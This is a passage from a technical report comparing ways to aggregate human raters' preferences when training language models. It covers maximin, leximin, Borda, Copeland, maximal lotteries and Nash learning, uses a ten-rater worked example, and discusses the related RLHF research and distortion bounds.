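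Under maximin, only the worst-off person affects the score. Suppose rater 7 calls a response T "not helpful, harmless" and the other nine call it "helpful, harmless". Raters 8 to 10 like T better than R and nobody likes it less, yet both responses score −1. Leximin (short for lexical maximin) breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest utilities, then the third-lowest, and so on. T's second-lowest utility is 1 and R's is −1, so leximin ranks T higher. Leximin therefore satisfies strong Pareto, which maximin doesn't. The two rules agree on P, Q and R because their lowest utilities all differ.

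### Levels without units

Ranking R above P under maximin requires knowing that rater 1 is worse off with P than rater 7 is with R, but not by how much. So the common recodings that produced six different rankings under the mean all produce the same one under maximin: Q, R, P. Designers still have to put the categories in order.

Recoding one rater's numbers separately can change the maximin ranking. Adding 4 to all of rater 1's numbers keeps the means in the same order but raises the lowest utility under P from −3 to 1. The lowest utilities under Q and R stay at 0.5 and −1 because other raters are the worst off there, so P moves from last to first. Differences in how strictly people rate also distort the minimum more than the mean. The strict rater who calls Q "not helpful" lowers its mean by 0.15 but its minimum by 1.5, which puts Q level with R.

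Maximin therefore suits a designer who believes that "not helpful" means roughly the same level of satisfaction for everyone, but who has no idea how large the steps between categories are. That combination is unusual. D'Aspremont and Gevers consider the argument for choosing leximin because it needs less information, and conclude that this advantage is illusory once someone is willing to compare people at all.

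### The equity condition

Leximin follows from a principle about conflicts between two people, which d'Aspremont and Gevers take from the economist Peter Hammond. Suppose raters i and j disagree about responses x and y, everyone else is indifferent, and i is worse off than j under both. The equity condition requires i's preference to win:

$$u_i(y)<u_i(x)<u_j(x)<u_j(y)\;\Rightarrow\; x \text{ is better than } y$$

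Suppose i rates response y "not helpful, harmful" and j rates it "helpful, harmless". For response x, i's rating is "neutral helpful, harmful" and j's is "not helpful, harmless". Moving from y to x raises i's score by 1.5 points and lowers j's by 2, so y has the higher mean, but the equity condition ranks x above y. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that leximin is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with independence, strong Pareto and anonymity.

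A condition about two people may look moderate, but repeated use of it lets one person outweigh any number of others. Start from utilities of (0, 10, 10). Raising the first person to 0.5 and lowering the second to 2 counts as an improvement, and so does then raising the first person to 1 and lowering the third to 2. So (1, 2, 2) beats (0, 10, 10), and with smaller steps the first person's gain could cover a thousand such losses. (A short list of rating categories doesn't always have enough intermediate levels for this chain.)

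Leximin can also be derived without assuming the equity condition. D'Aspremont and Gevers start from level comparability, add separability to the other three conditions, and show that either the worse-off person wins every such two-person conflict or the better-off person does. With levels alone, a rule can't tell a large loss from a small one, so it has to settle all these conflicts the same way. Excluding the rule that always favours the better-off leaves leximin. Utilitarianism satisfies all these conditions except the one restricting information to levels. A designer who rejects comparisons of gains, perhaps out of caution, therefore ends up with a rule that is extreme in how it treats people.

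### One rating can decide the result

Suppose rater 5 means to rate Q "neutral helpful, harmless" but clicks "not helpful, harmful". Q's maximin score drops to −3, tying it with P, and R wins, although four of the ten raters found R useless. Under the mean, the same slip lowers Q's score to 0.15 and P still ranks first. If instead rater 1 made the slip, and actually found P helpful and harmless, correcting it moves P from last place to first under maximin.

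Insincere ratings can have the same effect. Raters 1 to 6 all prefer R to Q, and any one of them can make R the winner by giving Q the lowest rating. A bounded scale limits exaggeration under averaging, but it doesn't help under maximin, because any rater can in effect veto a response by giving it the lowest permitted rating.

Recruiting more raters makes maximin more sensitive to rating mistakes. If 1% of ratings are accidental bottom marks, a response has about a 10% chance of receiving at least one from ten raters and a 63% chance from a hundred. The mean becomes more stable as the panel grows, but the minimum increasingly depends on whether anyone made a mistake.

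A reward model such as DPRM's, which predicts shares for six categories, normally puts at least a tiny share on each, so the minimum is −3 for every response. To rank them, a developer would have to ignore shares below some cut-off. With a cut-off of 5%, rater 1 still counts and P comes last, but with a cut-off of 15%, P's lowest remaining category is "helpful, harmless" and P comes first.

### Rawls and Harsanyi

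John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) gave maximin its place in moral philosophy. Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society's institutions from an "original position", in which nobody knows their own talents, interests or social position. He argued that they would choose the difference principle, which judges institutions by how the least advantaged fare. The thought experiment is very similar to Harsanyi's earlier equal-chance argument for the average, but Rawls held that people in the original position have no basis for assigning probabilities.

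Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, first attacked maximin as a rule for individual decisions. Suppose you live in New York and must choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane might crash and kill you, so under maximin you should take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is. Someone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street. Harsanyi thought the underlying fault was a failure of continuity, because the worst outcome keeps its full influence as its probability shrinks towards zero.

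His other cases concern distribution. A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under the difference principle, the doctor treats the cancer patient, who is worse off either way. In another, a very expensive treatment would slightly improve the condition of a severely disabled person, but society can pay for it only by denying higher education to some of its most gifted members. The principle requires the treatment no matter how many people lose their education or how much they wanted it.

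The same thing can happen with ratings. Suppose all ten raters label a response V "neutral helpful, harmful", which the table values at −1.5. Maximin prefers V to P, because P's lowest rating is −3. Nine people get a misleading answer instead of a good one so that rater 1 gets a slightly less bad one. The result would be the same with a million raters.

Rawls had several replies. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he separates maximin as a criterion of equity from the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty, and gives reasons for the first that don't depend on the second. This deals with the example of the job in Chicago, but not with the antibiotic case, which involves no uncertainty.

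He also thought some of these consequences were right, because sacrificing one person's interests so that others can gain more treats that person merely as a means, which Kant's ethics forbids. Harsanyi answered that patients aren't being used for anything when they don't receive a drug they had no prior claim to. If losing out does count as being used, the person who loses out on something they urgently need to meet someone else's trivial need has the stronger complaint. This seems a good answer, at least where nobody has a prior right to the benefit.

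Rawls had warned, about counterexamples in general, that every theory is probably wrong somewhere and that the question is which one is the best approximation. Harsanyi accepted this for minor details, and thought that his theory and Rawls's would agree in most everyday situations. But comparing them requires looking at the cases where they disagree, and Harsanyi aimed his examples at Rawls's most basic principle.

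Rawls's remaining reply is that he meant the principle for the basic institutions of a society, not for small-scale decisions such as which patient a doctor should treat. This answers the antibiotic example but hardly the one about expensive treatment, which concerns how a whole society spends its resources.

The scope of the principle matters for a language model because choosing one response resembles the doctor's decision, while choosing the rule that trains a widely used model is closer to designing an institution. In the earlier example, ten prompts each get a response with P's ratings. Every rater's total is 6 if a different rater is dissatisfied each time, but rater 1's total is −30 if rater 1 is always the dissatisfied one. Ten responses like Q would give everyone a total of 5. Maximin applied to each response picks Q every time in both cases. Applied to the totals, it picks P in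 the first case and Q in the second. These choices are much easier to defend, but making them requires developers to follow the same people across prompts and to assume that one person's ratings can sensibly be added up.

### Training for the worst-off group

Rawls's principle also compares classes of people more than individuals. In the lexical version, as Shenoy and Martin describe it, the worst-off representative person comes first, then the second-worst-off, and so on up to the best-off. Training methods that use maximin similarly learn one reward per group of raters, then improve the policy for whichever group has the lowest reward.

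Later researchers usually start from the method in *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). Chakraborty and colleagues begin with what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. When developers fit one reward to everyone's choices, it reproduces the pooled choice frequencies, in which each group counts in proportion to its share of the data. They prove that the gap between the resulting policy and the best policy for a given group has a lower bound, which rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share falls.

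"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, because when groups want different things, no single policy can be best for all of them, including one trained with maximin. The theorem shows that pooling disadvantages small groups with unusual preferences, but it doesn't establish whether those groups should get absolute priority.

Their method first sorts raters into groups without demographic labels. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It then refits each model to its own raters and repeats the two steps until the assignments stop changing. After that, each round of training finds the group u with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and runs a PPO update on that group's reward. The objective is

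$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r_u(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. This was a fairly easy test, since one review can satisfy both groups.

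The larger experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating raters from two groups. A single reward model's accuracy at predicting the minority's choices fell from 70% when the groups were equal in size to 42%, worse than chance, when the majority was ten times larger. Chakraborty and colleagues then used GPT-4 to judge the trained policies against the original model. The table shows how often each policy won by the minority group's preferences in three datasets.

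| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| single reward, groups at 10:1 | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |
| single reward, groups at 1:1 | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |

The majority lost little or nothing. But balancing the groups in the training data, without maximin, achieved nearly half of the improvement in the first dataset and over 70% in the other two. The test also used only 50 prompts, so the remaining differences of two or three points in the second and third datasets are weak evidence. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which learning rewards separately narrowed the gaps between groups. This result supports keeping groups apart in the data more than any particular way of combining them afterwards.

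### Small groups and missing zero points

MaxMin-RLHF works poorly for small minorities, the people it should help most. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated the film review experiment with smaller minorities and found that the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it did roughly as well as the majority. A group with few raters gets an unreliable reward model, and maximin trains to maximize that model's reward whenever the group appears to be the worst off.

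To fix this, they learn a shared set of features from everyone's choices and separate weights on those features for each group. With a minority of 1%, this raised the minority's average score on film reviews from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 when training on the true rewards. With a minority of 5% on school mathematics problems, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.29, compared with 0.41 for the true rewards. Sharing features helps when data is scarce, but with more data it can blur real differences between groups, and the original method did slightly better on the mathematics task with minorities of 15% and 20%.

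Another problem, fundamental to maximin, is that it compares reward levels between groups, but pairwise choices determine a reward only up to an added constant. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that this constant can differ between groups when each has its own reward. Adding 4 to one group's rewards can therefore change which group counts as worst off, just as adding 4 to rater 1's numbers did. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every group's reward is a weighted combination of the same known features, with no free constant. This assumption makes the comparison mathematically well defined, but it provides no evidence that two groups with equal rewards are equally well served.

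Group Robust Preference Optimization, from 2024, instead trains the policy directly on choices and minimises the largest training loss of any group. Loss is a poor measure of welfare, because a group whose members contradict one another will have a high loss under any policy. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, add that a group whose loss is below the maximum can still be far from the lowest loss it could achieve.

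Brodkey and colleagues therefore compare each group with its own best option. They divide the welfare a group would get from its best fixed probability distribution over responses by the welfare it gets from the trained policy. A ratio of 1 means the policy does as well as that best option, and a higher ratio means it does worse. The policy can give different users different responses based on what it knows about their groups. In a test with real people's ratings of four coffees, the worst group's ratio averaged 1.08 under this policy. It averaged 1.28 under a population-wide policy trained with Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no rival beats in pairwise choices. The population-wide policy did worse than choosing coffees at random, which gave 1.12, because it raised average welfare at the expense of some groups.

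A ratio of this kind doesn't depend on the unit of a group's utilities, but it needs a meaningful zero. It also changes the moral idea by giving no special claim to a group that is badly off under every available response, because the policy is already doing as well for that group as any fixed choice could.

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang and Peters, 2026) measures each reward against the past rewards of the same preference group. This removes differences in reward level between groups, so a group with generally low rewards doesn't lose influence on training. But maximin would use those differences to find the worst-off group.

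### Who defines the groups

Replacing individuals with groups makes the result less sensitive to a single careless rating, but the ranking then depends on how the designer chooses the groups. Suppose the designer scores each group by its members' mean rating and ranks responses by the lowest group score. This is ordinary maximin if each rater is a group of one, and the mean if all ten raters form one group. P's lowest group score is 1 − 4/g, where g is the size of rater 1's group, so P beats Q when that group has nine or more members and loses when it has seven or fewer.

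Clustering raters by their choices doesn't solve the problem, because developers still average within each cluster and still need all the assumptions that averaging requires. Rater 1 agrees with raters 2 to 6 that R is better than Q and disagrees with raters 7 to 10 about every pair. With two clusters, rater 1 would most likely join raters 2 to 6, who all rated P "helpful, harmless". P's score in that cluster would be 0.33, which would almost completely hide the harm to rater 1.

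Demographic labels have a similar weakness. Brodkey and colleagues cite earlier fairness research that found that guarantees for broad demographic groups can hide large errors for smaller groups inside them. Their method accepts overlapping groups, so a designer can include women, people over 60 and women over 60 at once. The number of comparisons it needs grows slowly with the number of groups but sharply as the smallest group shrinks. Somebody still has to list the groups in advance and know who belongs to them when the model is in use, so the method misses people who are harmed for a reason nobody recorded.

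### Between the minimum and the mean

A designer can also soften maximin by averaging over the worst-off fraction of raters, which doesn't require naming any groups. The worst-off raters can be different people for each response. The table shows the result for the ten raters.

| Lowest ratings averaged | P | Q | R | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (maximin) | −3 | 0.5 | −1 | Q, R, P |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | Q, then P and R tied |
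| 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.6 | Q, P, R |
| 9 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.11 | P, Q, R |
| 10 (the mean) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | P, Q, R |

Q ranks first until the average covers more than eight raters. This compromise needs more information than maximin does. Because it both picks out the lowest ratings and adds them up, it needs comparable units as well as comparable levels, and so it loses maximin's immunity to recoding. It also reduces the influence of a single rating only partly. When the average covers the worst-off half, a stray rating at the bottom of the scale has up to twice the effect it has on the mean.

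Distributionally robust training is closely related to maximin. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) and *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describe methods that train a policy for the worst case among data distributions close to the training data. If developers reweighted raters this way and gave no rater more than twice an equal share, the worst case would be exactly the average over the worst-off half of raters. But these methods mainly guard against differences between the training data and later use. They put extra weight on whatever the model handles worst, which may be unusual prompts rather than people it serves badly.

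Another family of rules moves smoothly from the mean to the minimum:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}e^{\alpha u_k}\right)$$

This is Hahami and colleagues' formula for an uncertain reward with α = −1/β, applied to people instead of estimates. It approaches the mean as α nears 0 and the minimum as α becomes more negative. In the ten-rater example, even a slight move away from the mean changes the winner, with Q overtaking P once α falls below about −0.12. R overtakes P below about −0.55.

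*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) adapts this formula to give more weight to groups that have scored poorly so far in training. The groups are countries in one dataset and American demographic groups in the other. The policy predicts how people in each group answer multiple-choice survey questions, and its reward for a group is the closeness of its prediction to that group's estimated answers. The adaptive weights improved the worst group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging. Training on the minimum usually produced a lower worst-group score than the adaptive weights did, probably because each update used only one group's reward. Exceptions include a small model whose average score was 0.823 with the minimum and 0.780 with adaptive weights. Rewards can be compared directly between groups because they all measure closeness on the same scale from 0 to 1, but they measure how accurately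 the model represents each group's opinions, which is little guide to how well a response serves anyone.

*MINT* (2026) applies the minimum to objectives instead of people, ranking each response by the objective on which it does worst. A response can't then make up for being harmful by being very helpful, whoever rates it. The paper presents this only as a remedy for responses that do well on one objective and badly on the rest.

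A designer can also keep the average and add a floor. Brodkey and colleagues describe a method by Latham and Moharrami (2026) that maximises the welfare of the target population, subject to a minimum level for protected groups and a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. If the ten-rater example had a floor of −1 for every rater, P would be excluded and Q would beat R on the mean. With a floor of −3, P would win. The designer has to justify the level of the floor, and a response that leaves someone just above it is penalised only through its effect on the mean.

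## Rules that use only rankings

A floor of −1 protects every rater equally only if −1 is equally bad for all of them, so it relies on level comparability. Rank-based rules don't require comparing levels or units across raters. They use only the order in which each rater ranks the responses, so a designer can drop the reward table. Under Arrow's theorem, such rules must give up one of Arrow's other conditions, often independence of irrelevant alternatives. They also treat a slight preference and an urgent one alike.

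### Borda, Condorcet and Copeland

The Borda count gives a response one point each time a rater prefers it to a competing response and half a point for each tie. The response's Borda score is its points divided by the number of comparisons. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every competitor in a head-to-head majority vote. The Copeland rule ranks responses by how many of these votes they win, so it gives a ranking even when there is no Condorcet winner.

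In the ten-rater example, rater 1 ranks R first, then Q, then P. Raters 2 to 6 rank P and R equal first, then Q. Raters 7 to 10 rank P first, then Q, then R.

| Response | Points against P | Points against Q | Points against R | Borda points | Head-to-head votes won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 9 | 6.5 | 15.5 | 2 |
| R | 3.5 | 6 | – | 9.5 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | – | 4 | 5 | 0 |

P is the Condorcet winner, and both Borda and Copeland give the order P, R, Q. The mean puts Q above R because each of the four raters who prefer Q loses three times as much from R as each of the other six gains. Ranking rules ignore the size of these differences and count only that six raters prefer R and four prefer Q. They also treat rater 1's −3 for P as an ordinary last place, so the result would be the same if rater 1 had scored P only slightly below Q.

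The Borda winner and the Condorcet winner can differ. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the first choice of a majority, so it is the Condorcet winner and wins under Copeland. But red wins under Borda, with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, because nobody ranks red last.

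The three people who favour blue can change this result by lying. If they claim to rank red last, blue still gets 6 points, while green rises to 5 and red falls to 4. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) point out in *Distributional Preference Learning* that raters whose choices train a reward model have the same incentive.

Some developers use the Copeland rule without intending to. They replace each split vote with the majority's choice before fitting a reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that a response's Borda score then counts only the pairwise majority votes it wins, which is its Copeland score.

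### Competing responses and near-duplicates

Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two under all of these rules. Adding green, which nobody prefers to red, makes red the Borda winner. The mean satisfies independence, so adding green doesn't change how it ranks blue and red.

The competing responses are usually samples from a language model, which often produces the same answer in several wordings. Suppose the pool for the ten-rater example also contains copies of a polite refusal, which all ten raters call "not helpful, harmless". Q gains ten points from each copy, because every rater prefers Q to the refusal. P gains nine, and R gains only eight, because raters 7 to 10 find R just as useless as the refusal.

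| Copies of the refusal | P | Q | R | Order of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.5 | 5 | 9.5 | P, R, Q |
| 3 | 42.5 | 35 | 33.5 | P, Q, R |
| 11 | 114.5 | 115 | 97.5 | Q, P, R |

No rater has changed how they rank P, Q and R, so the head-to-head votes among the three are unchanged. P remains the Condorcet winner, and Copeland's rule still gives the order P, R, Q.

Borda favours Q, the one response that all ten raters found adequate, only when the pool contains enough bad responses for Q to beat. With just P, Q and R available, Q comes last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, but for Q this depends on the other responses in the pool.

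Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard way of fitting a reward has this weakness. They call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of an existing response, as judged by some measure of distance between texts, hardly changes the fitted rewards. Their remedy weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so near-copies split one region between them. If the eleven refusals together counted as one competitor, the order would be P, R, Q again. They tested the method on answers to a single prompt, with language models as raters, and near-copies changed the standard fit much more than the weighted one.

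The weights depend on how the designer measures the distance between answers. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose may be almost identical by most measures of text similarity, but raters would be right to treat them very differently.

### Why fitted rewards follow the Borda count

Borda matters for language models because standard training from comparisons already uses it, at least in an idealised case. Suppose the developers know the exact share s(y, z) of raters who prefer y to z for every pair, sample all pairs equally often, and can give each response any reward they like. They then choose the rewards that make the Bradley–Terry formula fit these shares best. At the best fit, raising or lowering any one reward slightly makes no difference to the error, and for response y this condition works out as

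$$\sum_{z\neq y}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}\;=\;\sum_{z\neq y}s(y,z)$$

The left-hand side is the total that the fitted rewards predict, and the right-hand side is y's Borda score multiplied by the number of competitors. Including a comparison of y with itself adds one half to both sides and makes the left-hand side the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. Ranking responses by reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

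Fitting rewards to the ten-rater example puts P about 0.92 ahead of R and R about 0.69 ahead of Q. These rewards predict that R beats Q 67% of the time (the true share is 60%) and that P beats Q 83% of the time (the true share is 90%). Each response's average predicted win rate still matches its true average exactly.

The result is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Several statisticians rediscovered the equation, including Bradley and Terry. A 2009 paper by Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues states the link to Borda almost in its current form. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the result to RLHF, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats it as established.

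So a reward fitted to comparisons is generally not an average of raters' utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues show what it averages instead. If each rater always chooses the response they like better, the Borda score is the mean of

$$F_k(u_k(y))$$

over raters k, where $F_k$ turns a utility into the share of available responses that rater k likes less, with ties counting half. Extreme utilities lose most of their force in this conversion, because nothing can rank lower than last.

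They illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, the US government's aid for low-income students. For the poorer minority, the information may determine whether they can afford college. Mentioning the grants has a high average value but a low Borda score, so training makes the chatbot mention them less.

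Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild further condition, Borda and the average rank responses in the same order if each rater's departure from the average utility follows the same distribution for every response and is independent from one response to the next. Careless errors might meet these conditions, but the Pell Grant advice doesn't, because opinions on it vary much more than on ordinary advice.

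The same analysis applies when one dataset mixes several criteria. In Anthropic's comparison data, some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, but the reward model's training input doesn't include which criterion was used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of cases, one trained only on the harmlessness data in 4%, and one trained on both in 25%. The combined figure is consistent with a theory in which each criterion outvotes the other on some pairs, though other ways of mixing the data could also have produced it.

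### When a fitted reward overrules a unanimous panel

The theorem applies when developers can set each reward separately. Real reward models compute every reward from the same parameters, so changing one reward changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple version in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. It proves that the Bradley–Terry fit, along with a wide range of similar methods, can then rank one response above another that every rater prefers. These methods can also fail to reproduce the majority's ranking, even when that ranking is consistent and the features allow it. With unrestricted rewards, the Borda theorem rules out the first failure.

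A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the reward can depend only on length and accuracy, and a different panel of ten compares every pair of these responses:

| Response | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| short | 0 | 0 |
| short, with a tiny correction | 0 | 0.01 |
| medium | 1 | 0 |
| long | 3 | 1 |

All ten raters like accuracy, but length matters far more to them. Six want longer responses and four want shorter ones. The medium and long responses each beat the short one by six votes to four, so they should get similar rewards. But a positive weight on length raises the long response three times as much as the medium one. The fit offsets this with a negative weight on accuracy, about −0.34 compared with 0.28 for length. It therefore ranks the corrected short response below the uncorrected one, even though all ten raters prefer the corrected one. Their unanimous vote has almost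 no influence because the correction changes the features so little.

Ge and colleagues construct a rule that respects both unanimous preferences and consistent majorities. It starts from Copeland scores and allows only rankings that put unanimously preferred responses higher. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for linear rewards that violates the two conditions less often than the Bradley–Terry fit, including on real preference data. Halpern and colleagues note that later work extends the impossibility to richer kinds of reward model. These theorems prove that failures exist but do not estimate how common they are in a large reward model that learns its own features. A developer could check by testing the model on pairs where all the raters agreed.

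### What pairwise choices leave out

In general, no rule for combining comparisons can recover the average utility, because the comparisons don't contain enough information. *The Sign Estimator* gives a simple example in which response A is worth 1 more than response B to 70% of people and M less to the other 30%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people in the first group choose A about 73% of the time, so A wins at least 51% of all comparisons even if the second group never chooses it. A's average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3M, which is negative once M reaches 3 and has no lower limit. If everyone preferred A by 0.05, A would also win about 51% of comparisons. No method can use the share of wins alone to distinguish these populations.

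Procaccia and colleagues prove that this can happen with only two raters and two responses. Even with unlimited comparisons, any method's estimate of the mean rewards can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger assumptions that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features and that developers can ask about any combination of features. Under these assumptions, one comparison from each of many people is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. The method takes the direction in which each answer points in the space of features and adds these directions up over all the questions. For one person, this sum points the same way as that person's weights, so over the population it reveals the average weights.

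But Ge and colleagues also scale everyone's weight vector to the same length. This assumes that everyone cares equally in total, a form of unit comparability that a designer might have chosen rankings to avoid.

Rules that depend on the spread of utilities need even more information. Suppose half of a population wants formal responses and half wants casual ones, equally strongly. Every comparison splits evenly, as it would in a second population that is indifferent to formality but evenly divided over length. A very formal response pleases half of the first population and annoys the other half, while the second population doesn't care. Its average utility is zero in both populations, so a utilitarian rule loses nothing by confusing them. Maximin would rate the response much lower in the first, but one comparison per person can't distinguish the two populations.

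Asking each person two questions can tell the two populations apart. If both questions are about formality, people in the first population give matching answers, and people in the second don't. Ge and colleagues prove that, in their model, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. One graded comparison per person, which reports whether the preference exceeds some threshold of strength, is also enough. To use two comparisons, the developer has to know which answers came from the same person, and the usual datasets don't keep that information. Estimating fine details of the distribution also requires many more people than estimating its average.

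Halpern and colleagues list two other sources of information. Asking people to choose the best of three responses can identify the distribution under suitable conditions. The time someone takes to answer can also be evidence of how strongly they feel, and developers could record it without asking extra questions.

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) show that comparisons made one prompt at a time can miss a person's wish for proportionality or equal treatment across cases. Rater 1 might accept losing on one prompt but object to losing on all ten, and no choice between two responses to the same prompt can express that objection.

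### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. In another example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, Ana ranks red first, then blue, then green. Bob's order is green, red, blue, and Carla's is blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Each person's ranking is consistent, but there is no Condorcet winner, and Borda and Copeland both produce a three-way tie.

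A maximal lottery deals with this by choosing a response at random. Its probabilities are set so that if one response is drawn from the lottery and another from any other distribution, on average at least as many raters prefer the first as prefer the second. For the three colours, the lottery gives each a probability of one third. If there is a strict Condorcet winner, as P is in the ten-rater example, the lottery always chooses it.

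When three responses beat each other in a circle by unequal majorities, the lottery chooses each one with probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose A beats B by six votes to four, B beats C by six to four, and C beats A by eight to two. The margins are 2, 2 and 6, so the lottery chooses B 60% of the time and A and C 20% each. B is chosen most often because it beats C, which would otherwise be a strong choice because of its large majority over A.

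Finding a maximal lottery amounts to solving a game in which two players each pick a response and the raters' votes decide the winner. The lottery is an equilibrium strategy. Nash learning, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this idea to whole policies:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\;\Pr(\pi\text{'s response preferred to }\pi'\text{'s})$$

Developers train a model to predict which of two responses raters would prefer, then train the policy against opponents derived from its own earlier versions. They usually apply a KL penalty to both the policy and its opponent. Because the method doesn't assign each response a single reward, it can represent cycles in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no reward function could.

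Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning approximates a maximal lottery, and recommend it because it respects majorities and resists the influence of irrelevant options. Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change how often the lottery gives that answer. But according to Halpern and colleagues, adding a near-copy can change the lottery, however small the difference between the two responses.

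A maximal lottery randomizes between responses only when majorities conflict with one another. If only Q and R are available, six raters prefer R, so the lottery always chooses R and the other four always get a useless answer. A designer who wants to give a 40% minority its preferred answer 40% of the time needs a different rule.

### Distortion

Ranking rules ignore the strength of preferences, so they can produce a policy with lower average utility than the best one available. Economists and computer scientists measure this loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the rule produces. A rule with a distortion of 3 could produce a policy with only a third of the highest possible average utility.

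Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated it for methods that train language models. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference between the two utilities multiplied by a number η that measures how closely choices follow utility. They call this number β, but this report uses β for the KL penalty. When η is small, people often choose a response they like slightly less but seldom choose one they like much less, so the pooled shares contain some information about how strong people's preferences are. As η grows, people choose the response they prefer more reliably, and that information disappears.

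The choice between Q and R shows the effect. When the rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, raters 1 to 6 prefer R by 0.125 and raters 7 to 10 prefer Q by 0.375. If η is 5, the first group chooses R only 65% of the time, while the second chooses Q 87% of the time. Q therefore wins 56% of the comparisons, and it also has the higher mean reward. R wins a majority only when η is above about 12.5.

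Gölz and colleagues first prove that some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many responses. For large η this is close to η/2. Their proof uses a population in which a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from the rest. Everyone else gets a tiny utility from each of the other responses and nothing from the special one. With η at 5, a minority of about 2.5% balances a majority whose utility from the other responses is 0.01. Every comparison splits evenly, so nothing in the data singles out the special response, although its average utility is two and a half times that of any other.

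Nash learning achieves this limit exactly, and the reason is fairly simple. Its policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. The chance of winning is a curved function of two utilities, but it always lies below a straight-line function of them:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta(u-v)}}-\frac12\;\le\;\eta\left(\frac{u}{4}-\ell v\right),\qquad \ell=\frac{1}{2\eta}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-\eta}}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

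Let u be a person's utility from Nash learning's response and v their utility from the best policy's response. The left-hand side, averaged over people and responses, is at least zero, so the best average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) times the one Nash learning achieves, which is the bound above.

The proof for Borda, and so for Bradley–Terry reward learning without a KL limit, has to use the inequality twice, and the guarantee is the square of the same number. The true worst case may be better, but for large η it is at least about η, which is twice the figure for Nash learning.

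| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

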